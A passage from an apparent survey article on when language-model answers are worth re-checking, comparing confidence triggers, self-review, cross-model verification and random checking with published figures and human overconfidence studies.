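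To make these results comparable, the table uses the published figures to calculate how many errors each trigger would reach. If answers were checked at random, the share of errors reached would be about equal to the share of answers checked.

| Model and task | Answers checked | Errors reached |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, facts | 75% | 89% |
| clef, judging hallucinations | 75% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Luna, judging hallucinations | 35% | 53% |
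| GPT-6 Sol, judging hallucinations | 12% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, buried evidence | 4% | 15% |
| Non-generative model, biology | 40% | 88% |
| Non-generative model, cybersecurity | 40% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, PathVQA | 44% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VQA-RAD | 22% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SLAKE | 54% | 36% |

Confidence triggers beat random checking in eight of the ten rows. Both exceptions involve one small model tested on medical images. So for most of these systems, low confidence is a good reason to check an answer, but high confidence is a much weaker reason to skip the check.

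### Which errors are confident?

In the study by Huang and colleagues, two annotators examined 500 confident errors and confirmed that 98.6% were real factual errors rather than mistakes in marking. Confident errors were most common on moderately obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month.

Confident errors also seem to come in at least two kinds. When Mistral was confidently wrong on a set of questions about often obscure subjects, the first token of the right answer typically ranked 42nd among its candidates, so the model probably hadn't learned the answer. On a set of ordinary trivia questions, the right token typically ranked sixth, and it was in the top five for 46% of the errors. There the model may have learned something about the right answer but had a stronger association with a wrong one.

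A system that looks things up can also be confidently wrong because its search went wrong. In *R2VC*, Dixit and Pandey (2026) classified 250 errors from a system that checks claims against Wikipedia. The system was most overconfident when its search had failed, usually by finding a page about the wrong person or thing. Its confidence depended on how well the claim matched the passages it found, so a good match with the wrong page could score highly. Errors caused by thin or ambiguous evidence had the lowest confidence, so a confidence trigger would flag many of them. Dixit and Pandey chose the 250 errors to cover every level of confidence, so the sample can't show how common each kind is.

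Larger models may make fewer confident errors on some tasks. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) tested whether models could tell what follows from sentences with particles that have meanings such as "only" or "even". Two models with 70 billion parameters were rarely both confident and wrong. The exceptions included pairs of similar-looking sentences where one didn't follow from the other. In the factual study, however, Qwen3-14B made more confident errors than the smaller Qwen3-8B.

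Different models can share a confident error. In a small exploratory comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found 15 graduate-level science questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong. The models chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice the number expected by chance. Shared training data, a common misconception or a faulty question could each explain this overlap.

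Because confident errors cluster by subject, the same threshold can protect some users much better than others. In the second set of counts for Mistral-7B, 9% of the unchecked answers to ordinary trivia questions were wrong, compared with 21% of the unchecked answers to questions about often obscure subjects. When the non-generative model's confidence was 0.9 or more, its answers were wrong 3.9% of the time in biology, 7.5% in cybersecurity and 38% on questions about the scientific literature, though the last figure comes from only 21 answers. Reporting one error rate for the whole system would hide these differences, and people who mostly ask about a badly covered subject would receive many more unchecked errors than the average suggests.

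### Confident errors in people

People can also be overconfident on trick questions. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Mata (2023), in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, gave students three such problems and ten general-knowledge questions. On average, the students thought they had solved 2.41 of the three trick problems but had solved only 1.86. They slightly underestimated their scores on the general-knowledge questions.

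People were about as confident in their wrong answers to the trick problems as in their right answers to the general-knowledge questions, and a second experiment with 90 students found the same. A single confidence threshold for both kinds of question, if low enough to let through most of the right general-knowledge answers, would also let through most of the trick errors. But the students were even more confident when they solved a trick problem correctly, so a separate, higher threshold for such problems would catch some of the errors, if the person could recognise which problems were tricks.

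In medicine, some studies have found almost no difference in confidence between right and wrong diagnoses. Frey, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, had 24 physicians work through simulated cases of hormonal disease. The physicians got 47% of the 111 completed cases wrong. Their median confidence was 8 out of 10 whether they were right or wrong, and the number of test results they looked at didn't differ significantly either. They spent less time on those results when they were wrong (a median of 199 seconds, compared with 250). The researchers had picked the five cases that caused the most errors in a pilot, and none of the participants was an endocrinologist, so the study probably understates how useful physicians' confidence is in ordinary practice.

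Larger samples give more reliable estimates. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021) asked 117 trainee physicians to diagnose eight written cases each. On a 100-point scale, their confidence was about 12 points higher when they were right than when they were wrong. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, when clinicians felt mildly or very confident about a facial skin lesion, their diagnoses were four to seven percentage points more accurate than the average for all diagnoses.

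Even when confidence falls on harder cases, it may fall too little to be a safe trigger for checking. *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* found that accuracy fell from 70% on the easiest case to 35% on the hardest, while average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.3 out of 10. A dentist who asked for a second opinion only when their confidence was below 6 would often not ask for one on the hardest case.

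Physicians also don't reliably ask for help when they need it. Staal and colleagues cite an earlier study by Meyer and colleagues in which neither clinicians' confidence nor their intention to seek help correctly reflected their accuracy. In Staal and colleagues' own experiment, trainees wanted extra resources in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Yet they were clearly less confident when they were wrong. Requiring a second look at every low-confidence diagnosis might therefore have directed help better than the trainees' own requests did, though it would still have missed the errors they felt sure about.

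## If a confident error is checked, is it caught?

An advance budget can send a confident error to a checker, but that only helps if the checker corrects it. Mistral-7B's confident answers were right 75% of the time. With the harmful-change rate of 2% and the cost of 0.05 used earlier, checking all of them is worthwhile only if

$$0.25\,r - 0.75 \times 0.02 > 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad r > 0.26$$

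The check therefore has to correct more than 26% of the confident errors. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose confident answers were right 89% of the time, the check would have to correct about 62%.

### Four kinds of check

Suppose a model multiplies 47 by 36 and gets 1,682 instead of 1,692. It can review the answer by rereading its working, or run an answer-hidden check by multiplying again from scratch. It can also test one decisive point, whether the digits of the answer add up to a multiple of 9. They must, because 36 is a multiple of 9, but the digits of 1,682 add up to 17. The system can also give the problem to a different model or a calculator.

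If the model made the mistake because it was confident that 7 times 6 is 32, it will probably accept that step when it rereads it and repeat it when it starts again. Neither the digit test nor a calculator relies on the model's answer to 7 times 6. No similar test exists for the obscure birth date in the earlier example, so checking it requires an outside source.

### Reviewing and solving again

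In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested both of these checks on medical images, using five sets of questions and six small open models that read both images and text. Each model had roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. After answering, each model saw the image, the question and its own answer in a new conversation and judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. By the paper's figures, they also rejected about 19% of their right ones.

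Some of these verdicts depended very little on the answer being checked. In 255 cases, the researchers had Phi-4 judge two different answers to the same question. It accepted both in 187 of them, including 63 of the 68 cases where one answer was "yes" and the other "no".

Every model also judged the other models' wrong answers, without knowing which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high if it had written that answer itself. These ratios adjust for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. If a model would accept half of another model's errors, it would accept 70% of comparable errors of its own at a ratio of 2.32, and 90% at a ratio of 8.53.

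The answer was in a new conversation with no author's name, so the ownership bias described earlier can't explain this. The models may have blind spots that affect both answering and judging, or they may favour their own style. In another test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, models favoured their own answers in both groups, but by 7 percentage points more when the answers were wrong. A general preference for their own style therefore doesn't explain the whole effect, although most of that difference came from three of the six models.

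Hiding the first answer didn't solve the problem either. When models answered again without seeing their wrong answers, they gave the same answer or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. In a stricter count of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the new answers were right, while 75.7% repeated the original error or were compatible with it. The rest were different errors or unclear.

A second answer can still be a useful warning when it disagrees with the first. On one dataset, Jin and colleagues rejected any previously accepted answer that the second answer contradicted. This reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 72% to 65%, but raised the share of right answers rejected from 15% to 19%.

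Repeating the review didn't help. After five rounds of giving the model each verdict as feedback, only 1.5% to 5.9% of initially wrong answers were correct, depending on the dataset. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

These rates may not apply to larger models or to text. When the researchers also tested five small models on ordinary images, the models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often than on medical images.

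A review can do much better if it gives the model its first chance to reason. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning, then sent a message doubting the answer and asking whether it was sure. The model repaired 12% of its wrong answers when its reply was limited to 96 tokens, and 43% when the limit was 1,024. With the higher limit, the harmful-change rate also rose from 8% to 14%, but accuracy was still 5.7 points higher after the challenge than before it. A model that has already reasoned at length will probably gain less from a second look.

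### Testing one decisive point

Jin and colleagues propose a remedy, *MirageCheck*, that applies only to answers that an ordinary review has accepted. Such an answer might say, for example, that a scan shows fluid around the left lung when the fluid is on the right. *MirageCheck* uses the same model throughout, but each stage starts a new conversation with limited information.

In the *Contrast* stage, the model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. If its new answer is "right", it receives both answers in a further prompt, without the image, and writes a neutral question that would separate them, such as "On which side is the fluid?" In the *Measure* stage, the model sees the image and this new question, but neither answer, and records what it observes. In the *Bind* stage, it reads that observation and picks the answer the observation supports, without being told which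 answer came first. The first answer is kept only if the model picks it.

The second answer therefore helps decide what to look for, but it doesn't count as a vote. The table averages results over the six models. The middle row shows the strongest rival method, in which the model gathers evidence from the image before it sees the answer. The last column is calculated from the paper's other figures.

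| Check | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 71.0% | 19% |
| Evidence gathered first | 59.4% | 26% |
| MirageCheck | 44.8% | 36% |

MirageCheck caught many more errors than the ordinary review, but it also rejected almost twice as many right answers. Balanced accuracy, which weights the two kinds of mistake equally, rose only from 55% to 60%, where 50% is chance. In another, more favourable set of averages in the paper, the share of wrong answers accepted fell from 72.9% to 39.5% and balanced accuracy rose to 61%.

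On one dataset, MirageCheck raised balanced accuracy by nearly eight points. Rejecting accepted answers at random, with the same limit on rejections, lowered it by a point, so the improvement doesn't come only from rejecting more answers.

A separate experiment supports the idea that evidence helps only when it bears on the decisive point. The models judged statements about whether a marked region lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. They were correct in 48% of attempts without help, 57% when told the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when told the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant.

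MirageCheck used about nine model calls per answer on the two datasets where the researchers counted them. It was more accurate than either nine ordinary reviews or nine fresh attempts, but the researchers ran this comparison at a temperature of zero. At that setting, a model gives nearly the same output each time, so the eight extra reviews or attempts could add little.

Even when MirageCheck caught an error, the model rarely found the right answer. Replacing the ordinary review with MirageCheck in the five-round loop prevented the loss of accuracy, but final accuracy was 41.3%, almost the same as at the start.

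### Asking a different model

A different model may not share the first one's mistake. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied this with 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including maths, logic puzzles and factual questions. They compared models that checked their own solutions, solutions from the same model family, and solutions from other families. Their measure, *verifier gain*, is the accuracy of the solutions a checker accepts minus the accuracy of all solutions:

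$$\text{gain}=P(\text{right}\mid\text{accepted})-P(\text{right})$$

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so 73% of the accepted answers are right, 13 percentage points more than without the checker.

Checking answers from another model family gave the largest gains, and self-checking the smallest. The more a checker's own solutions resembled those it was judging, the more wrong ones it accepted. Training models to reason made them better at checking other families' work but reduced the gain from checking their own. A likely reason is that such models already check themselves while solving, so the errors left in their answers have often survived one check. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' outputs and 73%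 of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1% to 2% for two older families.

The errors of stronger models may also be harder to fix. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites a 2026 study by Li in which weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones.

Lu and colleagues found larger gains on maths problems and logic puzzles than on questions that depend on knowledge. A completed Sudoku is easy to check against the rules even if it was hard to solve, but checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as recalling it.

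Verifier gain probably overstates the benefit of checking for confident errors. It estimates the improvement if the first model keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. Suppose the model in our example gets the same 60 questions right every time and repeats the same wrong answers to the other 40. The formula still gives a gain of 13 points, but the real gain would be zero because more attempts would change nothing. Many confident errors repeat like this. To correct them, the second model would have to supply the right answer as well as reject the wrong one, and it may make the same mistake itself.

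### Does a self-check add to token probabilities?

A self-check could also serve as a second confidence signal and catch errors that the first signal missed. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this by comparing the P(True) score with the average and the sum of the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, which the first pass provides without extra computation. Five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers difficult science, and TruthfulQA, which invites common misconceptions. The table gives AUROC for three of the models.

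| Questions | Model | Average | Sum | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen-7B | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| | Phi-2 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen-7B | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| | Phi-2 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

On the science questions, the self-check ranked the Qwen and Phi models' answers much better than the average did, though the average was barely better than chance there. On TruthfulQA, the sum did better than the self-check for all five models. TinyLlama, the smallest model, had a self-check AUROC of 0.36, so it tended to rate wrong answers above right ones. The wording of the check also mattered more on these questions. For a smaller Qwen model, the AUROC was 0.62 with one prompt and 0.55 with another.

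Errors from misconceptions probably resemble confident errors more than slips in reasoning do, so the poor results on TruthfulQA are a bad sign for self-checking. But the two sets of questions differ in other ways, and Phalod doesn't claim to have isolated the cause. The sum and the average also sometimes select different answers, so their AUROCs cover partly different sets of answers.

### Detecting an error and correcting it

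A model may recognise that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, measured these two abilities separately. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence. It was then shown each answer again, labelled it correct or incorrect, and gave a final answer.

Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, its earlier confidence predicted which errors it would detect with an AUROC of about 0.70, while token probabilities were close to chance. Gemma nearly always changed the wrong answers it rejected, and in the final step it also changed 27% of those it had accepted. Only about a third of the changed answers in each group were right. By these figures, Gemma corrected about 30% of the errors it detected and 8% to 9% of those it accepted.

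Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, its stated confidence didn't predict which changes would succeed (AUROC 0.52). Combining stated confidence with the model's other outward signals did no better.

Kumaran and colleagues found a better signal inside the network. The prompt that asked Gemma to verify its answer had a line break right after the answer. In a language model, each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the activations at the line break can combine information from the question and the complete answer but can't reflect the request to verify that follows. A linear probe on these activations predicted very well which wrong answers Gemma would reject (0.96), and much less well which changed answers would be right (0.61).

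Another experiment tested whether the network uses this signal. Scrambling the representation of the answer destroyed Gemma's ability to detect errors, and then restoring the original activations at the line break recovered about 74% of that ability. The experiment didn't test error correction, so the evidence there is only that the activations predict success.

The signal for a successful correction was stronger in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B (0.68), and in Gemma on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another (0.86). But a probe trained on one of Gemma's tasks was close to chance on the other. A developer who wanted to check only correctable errors would need to train a separate probe for each kind of task, using labeled correction attempts.

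Missing knowledge probably explains many of the failed corrections. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible wrong answers written by another model, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers to the same set of questions. When it changed the other model's answers, its new answer was right more than 80% of the time. Gemma already knew the answers to most of these questions, but its own errors came only from the ones it had got wrong, so the difference doesn't necessarily show a bias towards its own answers.

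### Why people correct confident errors more easily

Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) found that after people were told the right answers, their confident errors were the most likely to be corrected on a later test. Psychologists call this the *hypercorrection effect*. Butterfield and Metcalfe had expected confident errors to be the hardest to correct, because a strong memory should interfere with learning a new answer.

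How easily people correct confident errors depends on outside information. *The correction of errors committed with high confidence* (Butterfield and Metcalfe, 2006) states that people correct these errors easily as long as the feedback includes the right answer. A review, *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, says that only telling people whether they were right isn't particularly helpful. It also suggests that feedback on a confident error may be especially memorable because it contradicts what the person expected.

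Hypercorrection also doesn't require the feedback to be true. In an experiment in *Memory and truth*, 24 people who had made errors received either the right answer or another wrong one. In both conditions, the more confident they had been in their error, the more likely they were to adopt the new answer. The correlation was 0.26 for true feedback and 0.40 for false feedback. The correction isn't always permanent either, as Butler, Fazio and Marsh report in *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*.

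A model that checks itself receives no such feedback. A search engine or a calculator can give it the correct answer, while a failed software test reveals an error without giving the correction. Outside feedback also has to be reliable, since a model may overreact to disagreement, as Gemma 3 12B did in the latitude experiment.

### The missing repair rate

The most useful figure would be the repair rate, the share of errors that checking fixes, at each level of initial confidence. None of these studies reports it, and no other published study seems to either. An average repair rate isn't enough, because a check might fix many of the errors a model was unsure about and almost none of those it was confident about.

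Lee reports that, with the longer replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers in which it had at least 90% confidence, compared with 13.6% of all its right answers. Lee doesn't report matching figures for wrong answers, which are needed to tell whether checking catches confident errors.

The trivia experiment by Kumaran and colleagues comes closest to answering this. Gemma repaired roughly 15% of its errors, and its initial confidence only weakly predicted which ones (AUROC 0.57). The more confident errors were probably repaired less often, because Gemma was more likely to accept them on review. If repair rates differed only between the more confident and less confident halves of the errors, they would be about 12% and 18% respectively. The rate could be lower still among the most confident errors.

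The best evidence on errors above a high confidence threshold comes from the factual study by Huang and colleagues, where self-review removed 6% to 7% of the confident errors in two models. Removing an error could mean withdrawing the answer without finding the right one. All these estimates are well below the 26% needed to justify checking Mistral's confident answers, but they come from models answering from memory. Looking facts up could correct far more errors, though a developer would need to measure how often the search finds the right page when the model is confidently wrong.

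## Which rule does better on finished answers at equal cost?

In most published comparisons, choosing which finished answers to check beats checking them all, because it uses less computation and changes fewer correct answers. A harder test is to compare it with spending the same computation on checking answers chosen at random or by looking only at the question. Few studies include that test, but some publish enough figures to calculate how random choice would have done.

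### Checking all the answers or only some

*Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compares these rules using a system called SEVRA. One model, Qwen3-4B, both solves the problems and checks the answers, without any retraining. It gets up to 4,096 tokens for its first attempt, and if it runs out before giving an answer, a short extra call prompts it for one. A gate then either accepts the answer or sends it to be checked. In a check, the model sees its attempt and runs at least two tests suited to the problem, such as putting the answer back into the equation. It is instructed to change the answer only if a test fails.

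The gate predicts whether a check will repair the answer, which is closer to the checking rule than confidence alone. Dip and colleagues trained three gates on 2,000 competition maths problems on which they had already run the check. The simplest is a statistical formula with inputs such as the number of tokens, whether the attempt reached its limit, and a rough estimate of the problem's difficulty. The other two are small language models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, that also read the problem and the attempt.

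The table gives results for the 1.7B gate on MATH500 (500 competition problems) and GSM8K. The paper reports no gate result for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Repairs and harmful changes are shares of all questions, and the repairs can be calculated from the accuracies and the harmful changes.

| Questions | Rule | Accuracy | Answers checked | Repairs | Harmful changes | Tokens per question |
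|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Check none | 59.0% | 0% | – | – | 4,313 |
| | Check all | 75.5% | 100% | 18.7% | 2.2% | 8,125 |
| | Check selected answers | 76.3% | 48.2% | 18.3% | 1.0% | 7,104 |
| | Longer first attempt | 76.0% | 0% | – | – | 5,124 |
| GSM8K | Check none | 93.4% | 0% | – | – | 1,180 |
| | Check all | 93.4% | 100% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2,932 |
| | Check selected answers | 94.5% | 3.0% | 1.1% | 0% | 1,335 |
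| | Longer first attempt | 94.5% | 0% | – | – | 1,157 |
| CommonsenseQA | Check none | 76.5% | 0% | – | – | 2,234 |
| | Check all | 72.3% | 100% | 1.8% | 5.9% | 4,794 |

On MATH500, selective checking kept nearly all the repairs that came from checking every answer and avoided more than half of the harmful changes. It scored 0.8 points higher, which wasn't a statistically significant difference, but the drop in harmful changes was significant. On GSM8K, checking every answer spoiled as many answers as it repaired, while selective checking got most of the benefit with 3% of the checks. On CommonsenseQA, checking every answer lowered accuracy by 4.17 points.

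In pilot runs, Dip and colleagues also had the model solve the problem again from scratch. They dropped this method because it caused substantially more harmful changes and gave lower accuracy. Starting over discards any good work in the first attempt.

### What the gate detected

The published rates imply that 227 of the 500 attempts on MATH500 ran out of tokens, and that these attempts account for 200 of the 205 errors. On GSM8K, only 38 of the 1,319 attempts ran out.

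| Attempts | Number | Check none | Check all | Check selected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, truncated | 227 | 11.9% | 48.7% | 49.1% |
| MATH500, completed | 273 | 98.2% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| GSM8K, truncated | 38 | 15.8% | 52.6% | 52.6% |
| GSM8K, completed | 1,281 | 95.7% | 94.6% | 95.7% |

These figures imply that a rule that checks only truncated attempts would score 75.7% on MATH500 and 94.5% on GSM8K. The three trained gates did little or no better, scoring between 75.7% and 76.3% on MATH500 and 94.5% on GSM8K. SEVRA is therefore good evidence for deciding after the attempt, when the system knows whether the model finished, but it provides little evidence about confidence triggers.

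Many of the repairs also supplied an answer the marking software could read where there had been none, rather than correcting a wrong answer. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) separates this effect on accuracy from that of changing answers that were already readable. Among 12 combinations of model and task in which at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, supplying readable answers affected accuracy more than changing readable ones. In tests of two much larger models, a second pass raised accuracy by up to 27.5 points, and changes to readable answers contributed nothing to the net gain.

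SEVRA's extra call for an answer should have fixed most cases where the only problem was that the answer couldn't be read. Its truncated attempts more often stopped partway through the reasoning, and the "check" gave the model room to finish.

### A longer first attempt

Raising the token limit without any checking improved accuracy on MATH500 about as much as selective checking did, as expected if the model mainly needed more tokens. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, accuracy was 76.0%, and the model used 28% fewer tokens than with selective checking. With a limit of 6,144, accuracy was 68.0%. On GSM8K, the model used slightly fewer tokens with the higher limit than with the lower one, because fewer attempts needed an extra call to get an answer.

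The longer attempt's budget is set in advance, but it is used for solving rather than checking, so the result can't settle whether checking effort should be fixed beforehand. It does show that selective checking was largely making up for a token limit that was too low. Dip and colleagues advise developers to tune the first attempt before adding a gate. They didn't try a gate after the longer attempt. Since 22.8% of those attempts on MATH500 still ran out of tokens, the two together might have done better than either alone.

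### Random checking at the same cost

Dip and colleagues report no random baseline, but the lottery formula from the first section supplies one. Equal cost has to mean equal tokens here, because the gate picks the problems that take longest to check. The checks it ran used about 5,800 tokens each, while the ones it skipped would have used about 2,000. It ran 48% of the checks but spent 73% of the tokens, so a lottery with the same tokens could check 73% of the answers. Its expected accuracy would be

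$$59.0 + 0.73 \times (75.5 - 59.0) \approx 71.1$$

The last column below repeats this calculation for other rules that the paper tests on MATH500.

| Rule | Evidence | Answers checked | Accuracy | Random, same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated difficulty | Question | 91.4% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Risk that the attempt is incomplete | Attempt | 64.0% | 74.9% | 73.0% |
| Simplest gate | Question and attempt | 45.0% | 75.9% | 70.8% |
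| 1.7B gate | Question and attempt | 48.2% | 76.3% | 71.1% |

The gates beat random checking by about five points, while the rule based only on the question matched it. But that rule checked nearly every answer, so it had almost no room to do better than chance. A fair test would set it to check about half of the answers.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues included a lottery in their tests of sending low-confidence answers back for reasoning. They tested three models on seven sets of questions. For each model, they set the threshold using a tenth of the questions, aiming to stay within one point of the accuracy it gets by always reasoning. The table shows the signal that saved the most reasoning for each model. This makes the method look better than it would in practice, because nobody would know the best signal in advance. The last two columns come from their formula.

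| Model | Signal | Questions sent to reasoning | Reasoning tokens saved | Accuracy | Random, same number of questions | Random, same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Margin | 68% | 13% | 79.1% | 71.7% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | P(True) | 74% | 19% | 82.8% | 79.6% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | P(True) | 91% | 7% | 78.4% | 77.1% | 77.6% |

For GPT-OSS-20B, the advantage over random selection falls from 7.4 points to 2.7 when both methods use the same number of tokens, because the questions the model answered confidently also needed little reasoning.

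On GPT-OSS-20B, two other signals, stated percentages and P(True), often did worse than the lottery. On Qwen3-8B, no signal consistently beat the lottery across budgets. Stated percentages saved almost no effort, because staying within one point of full accuracy meant sending at least 98.9% of questions to reasoning on all three models. At the thresholds in the table, the triggers missed few errors that reasoning would have fixed (about 1% of all questions), but only because they sent questions to reasoning so readily. On half of all questions, Qwen3-8B had already answered correctly and still went on to reason.

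Tests of other systems also show gains over random selection. In *JOVE* (2026), choosing checks by their expected information and cost beat the best random rate by 7.0 points on a set of multi-step questions, within the same cost limit. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), a fast verifier that doesn't generate text passed its least confident judgements about factual claims to a frontier model. This beat passing on random claims by 0.65 to 2.51 points at all six budgets, but only one difference was statistically clear.

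That study also shows that a saving alone isn't evidence of a good signal. Passing 30.9% of claims to the frontier model at random cost $2.81 per thousand claims and scored 73.4, while using the frontier model for every claim cost $8.93 and scored 73.8. Nearly all of the saving came from using the frontier model less often, rather than from choosing which claims to send it.

### How much harm does checking everything do?

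The figures from Lewis-Lim and colleagues also imply that reasoning turns a right answer into a wrong one on between 4% and 5% of all questions for each model. They compare the real rules with an ideal rule that reasons only when the direct answer is wrong. The ideal rule is more accurate than always reasoning only because it avoids these changes, so the gap in accuracy between the two gives their rate.

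Self-review can do much more damage. Across 82 combinations of model and task, Zhang found that revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39, including 20 of the 28 on yes/no reading questions. In one extreme case, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 81.7% to 40.4% on causal reasoning, but scored 80.5% with a gate. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% after revising them all, and 86.0% with a gate. Zhang warns that the gates' figures may be too high, because it can't be confirmed from the surviving records that every gate was tested on questions it wasn't trained on.

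The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions to reconsider the same answers to the reading questions. Average accuracy fell with all five, but it fell least with a neutral request to double-check. Prompts that pushed harder for a new answer added more harmful changes than repairs.

A formula from Chen and colleagues gives the point at which a trigger breaks even, leaving aside the cost of the checks. If repair and harm rates don't depend on confidence, a trigger raises accuracy only when

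$$\frac{\text{share of wrong answers checked}}{\text{share of right answers checked}} > \frac{\text{harmful changes from checking all}}{\text{repairs from checking all}}$$

For SEVRA's check on CommonsenseQA, the right side is 5.94/1.77, or about 3.4. The Mistral-7B trigger described earlier flagged 89% of wrong answers and about 55% of right ones for checking, a ratio of 1.6. A trigger no more selective than that would lower accuracy on CommonsenseQA, though less than checking everything would. On MATH500 the right side is 0.12, so almost any trigger would raise accuracy over no checking, and the remaining reason to be selective is to save compute.

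### Does the answer add anything to the question?

A late rule can use both the question and the answer, so its success doesn't prove that it needed the answer. Jenq and Shen (2026), in *BudgetVerify*, had a good opportunity to separate the two. Their system answers questions about company accounts from FinQA, a test that requires finding figures in tables and text and calculating with them. A router then picks one of three levels of checking:

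- no check
- a light check that keeps the answer unless it contains an obvious slip, such as a wrongly copied number
- a full check, in which the model solves the question again without seeing its answer, a calculator does the arithmetic, and the system then compares the two answers

To train the router, Jenq and Shen ran all three levels on the training questions. The target for each question was the level with the highest correctness minus λ times token use, where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They trained a separate router for each of 26 values of λ, because a higher λ penalises token use more and so favours lighter checks.

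The router uses three groups of features. The first group comes from the question and its source, and includes features such as the number of dates and the size of the table. The second comes from the answer and consists of the unit, the formula and the model's confidence (high, medium or low). The third compares the question with the answer, for example to flag a question about a percentage that received an answer in dollars. Such a mismatch could reveal an error made with high confidence, because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

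For all six models, from GPT-5.4 and the Qwen family, the routers gave a better trade-off between accuracy and tokens than using the same level of checking for every answer. In some cases they matched or beat the full check's accuracy with fewer tokens, partly because the full check sometimes revised answers that were already right.

However, Jenq and Shen didn't test a router that used only the features of the question and its source, so their study doesn't show how much of the gain required seeing the answer and how much could have come from identifying hard questions and setting the budget in advance. They also didn't compare the routers with random mixtures of the three levels. Their curves show only the trained routers that did best on the test questions, which makes the trade-off look somewhat better than a developer could expect.

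The clearest evidence is still the earlier comparison by Pishehvar and colleagues, where seeing answers first helped on GSM8K but hardly at all on synthetic arithmetic.

### When a fixed or random rule wins

A check that runs on every question can be hard to beat if the available checks tend to make the same mistakes. In *RouteAudit*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave routers a small model's and a larger model's answers to GSM8K problems. A router could request up to two or three checks, depending on the set-up, before the system picked an answer. The checks were the small model's rating of its own answer, the larger model's rating of its own answer, and the larger model's comparison of the two answers.

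At the main price per check, none of the 480 trained routers did better than the best fixed choice, which was to run the same single check every time. Several earlier routers did worse than running two fixed checks on every question. The worst lost 17 points, mainly because it relied on the small model's unreliable self-rating and accepted answers too readily.

This is only weak evidence that routing can't help. With 1,319 test questions and hundreds of comparisons, the statistical method would have detected a true three-point gain only 44% of the time. Also, all the checks examined the same pair of answers, and none ran code or used another independent source.

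Random checking can do better than confidence-triggered checking when several models fail together. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) works this out for nine AI workers that vote on each case, using the size of the majority as the measure of confidence. Each worker is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases a shared failure makes most of them wrong. A confidence trigger sends close votes (5–4 or 6–3) to a checker that is wrong 2% of the time.

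When workers are wrong 80% of the time in a shared failure, checking near ties leaves an error rate of 7.9%, compared with 9.1% for checking the same number of cases at random. When they are wrong 90% of the time, 24% of unanimous votes are wrong, and checking near ties leaves an error rate of 10.0%, compared with 9.4% for random checks. Checking unanimous votes first works best in this case, leaving an error rate of 6.7%, but choosing that rule requires knowing that shared failures are this severe. These results also depend on a checker that doesn't share the failure. If the checker is always wrong in shared failures, checking everything raises the error rate from 11.6% to 11.8% in the 80% case.

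### Which errors remain?

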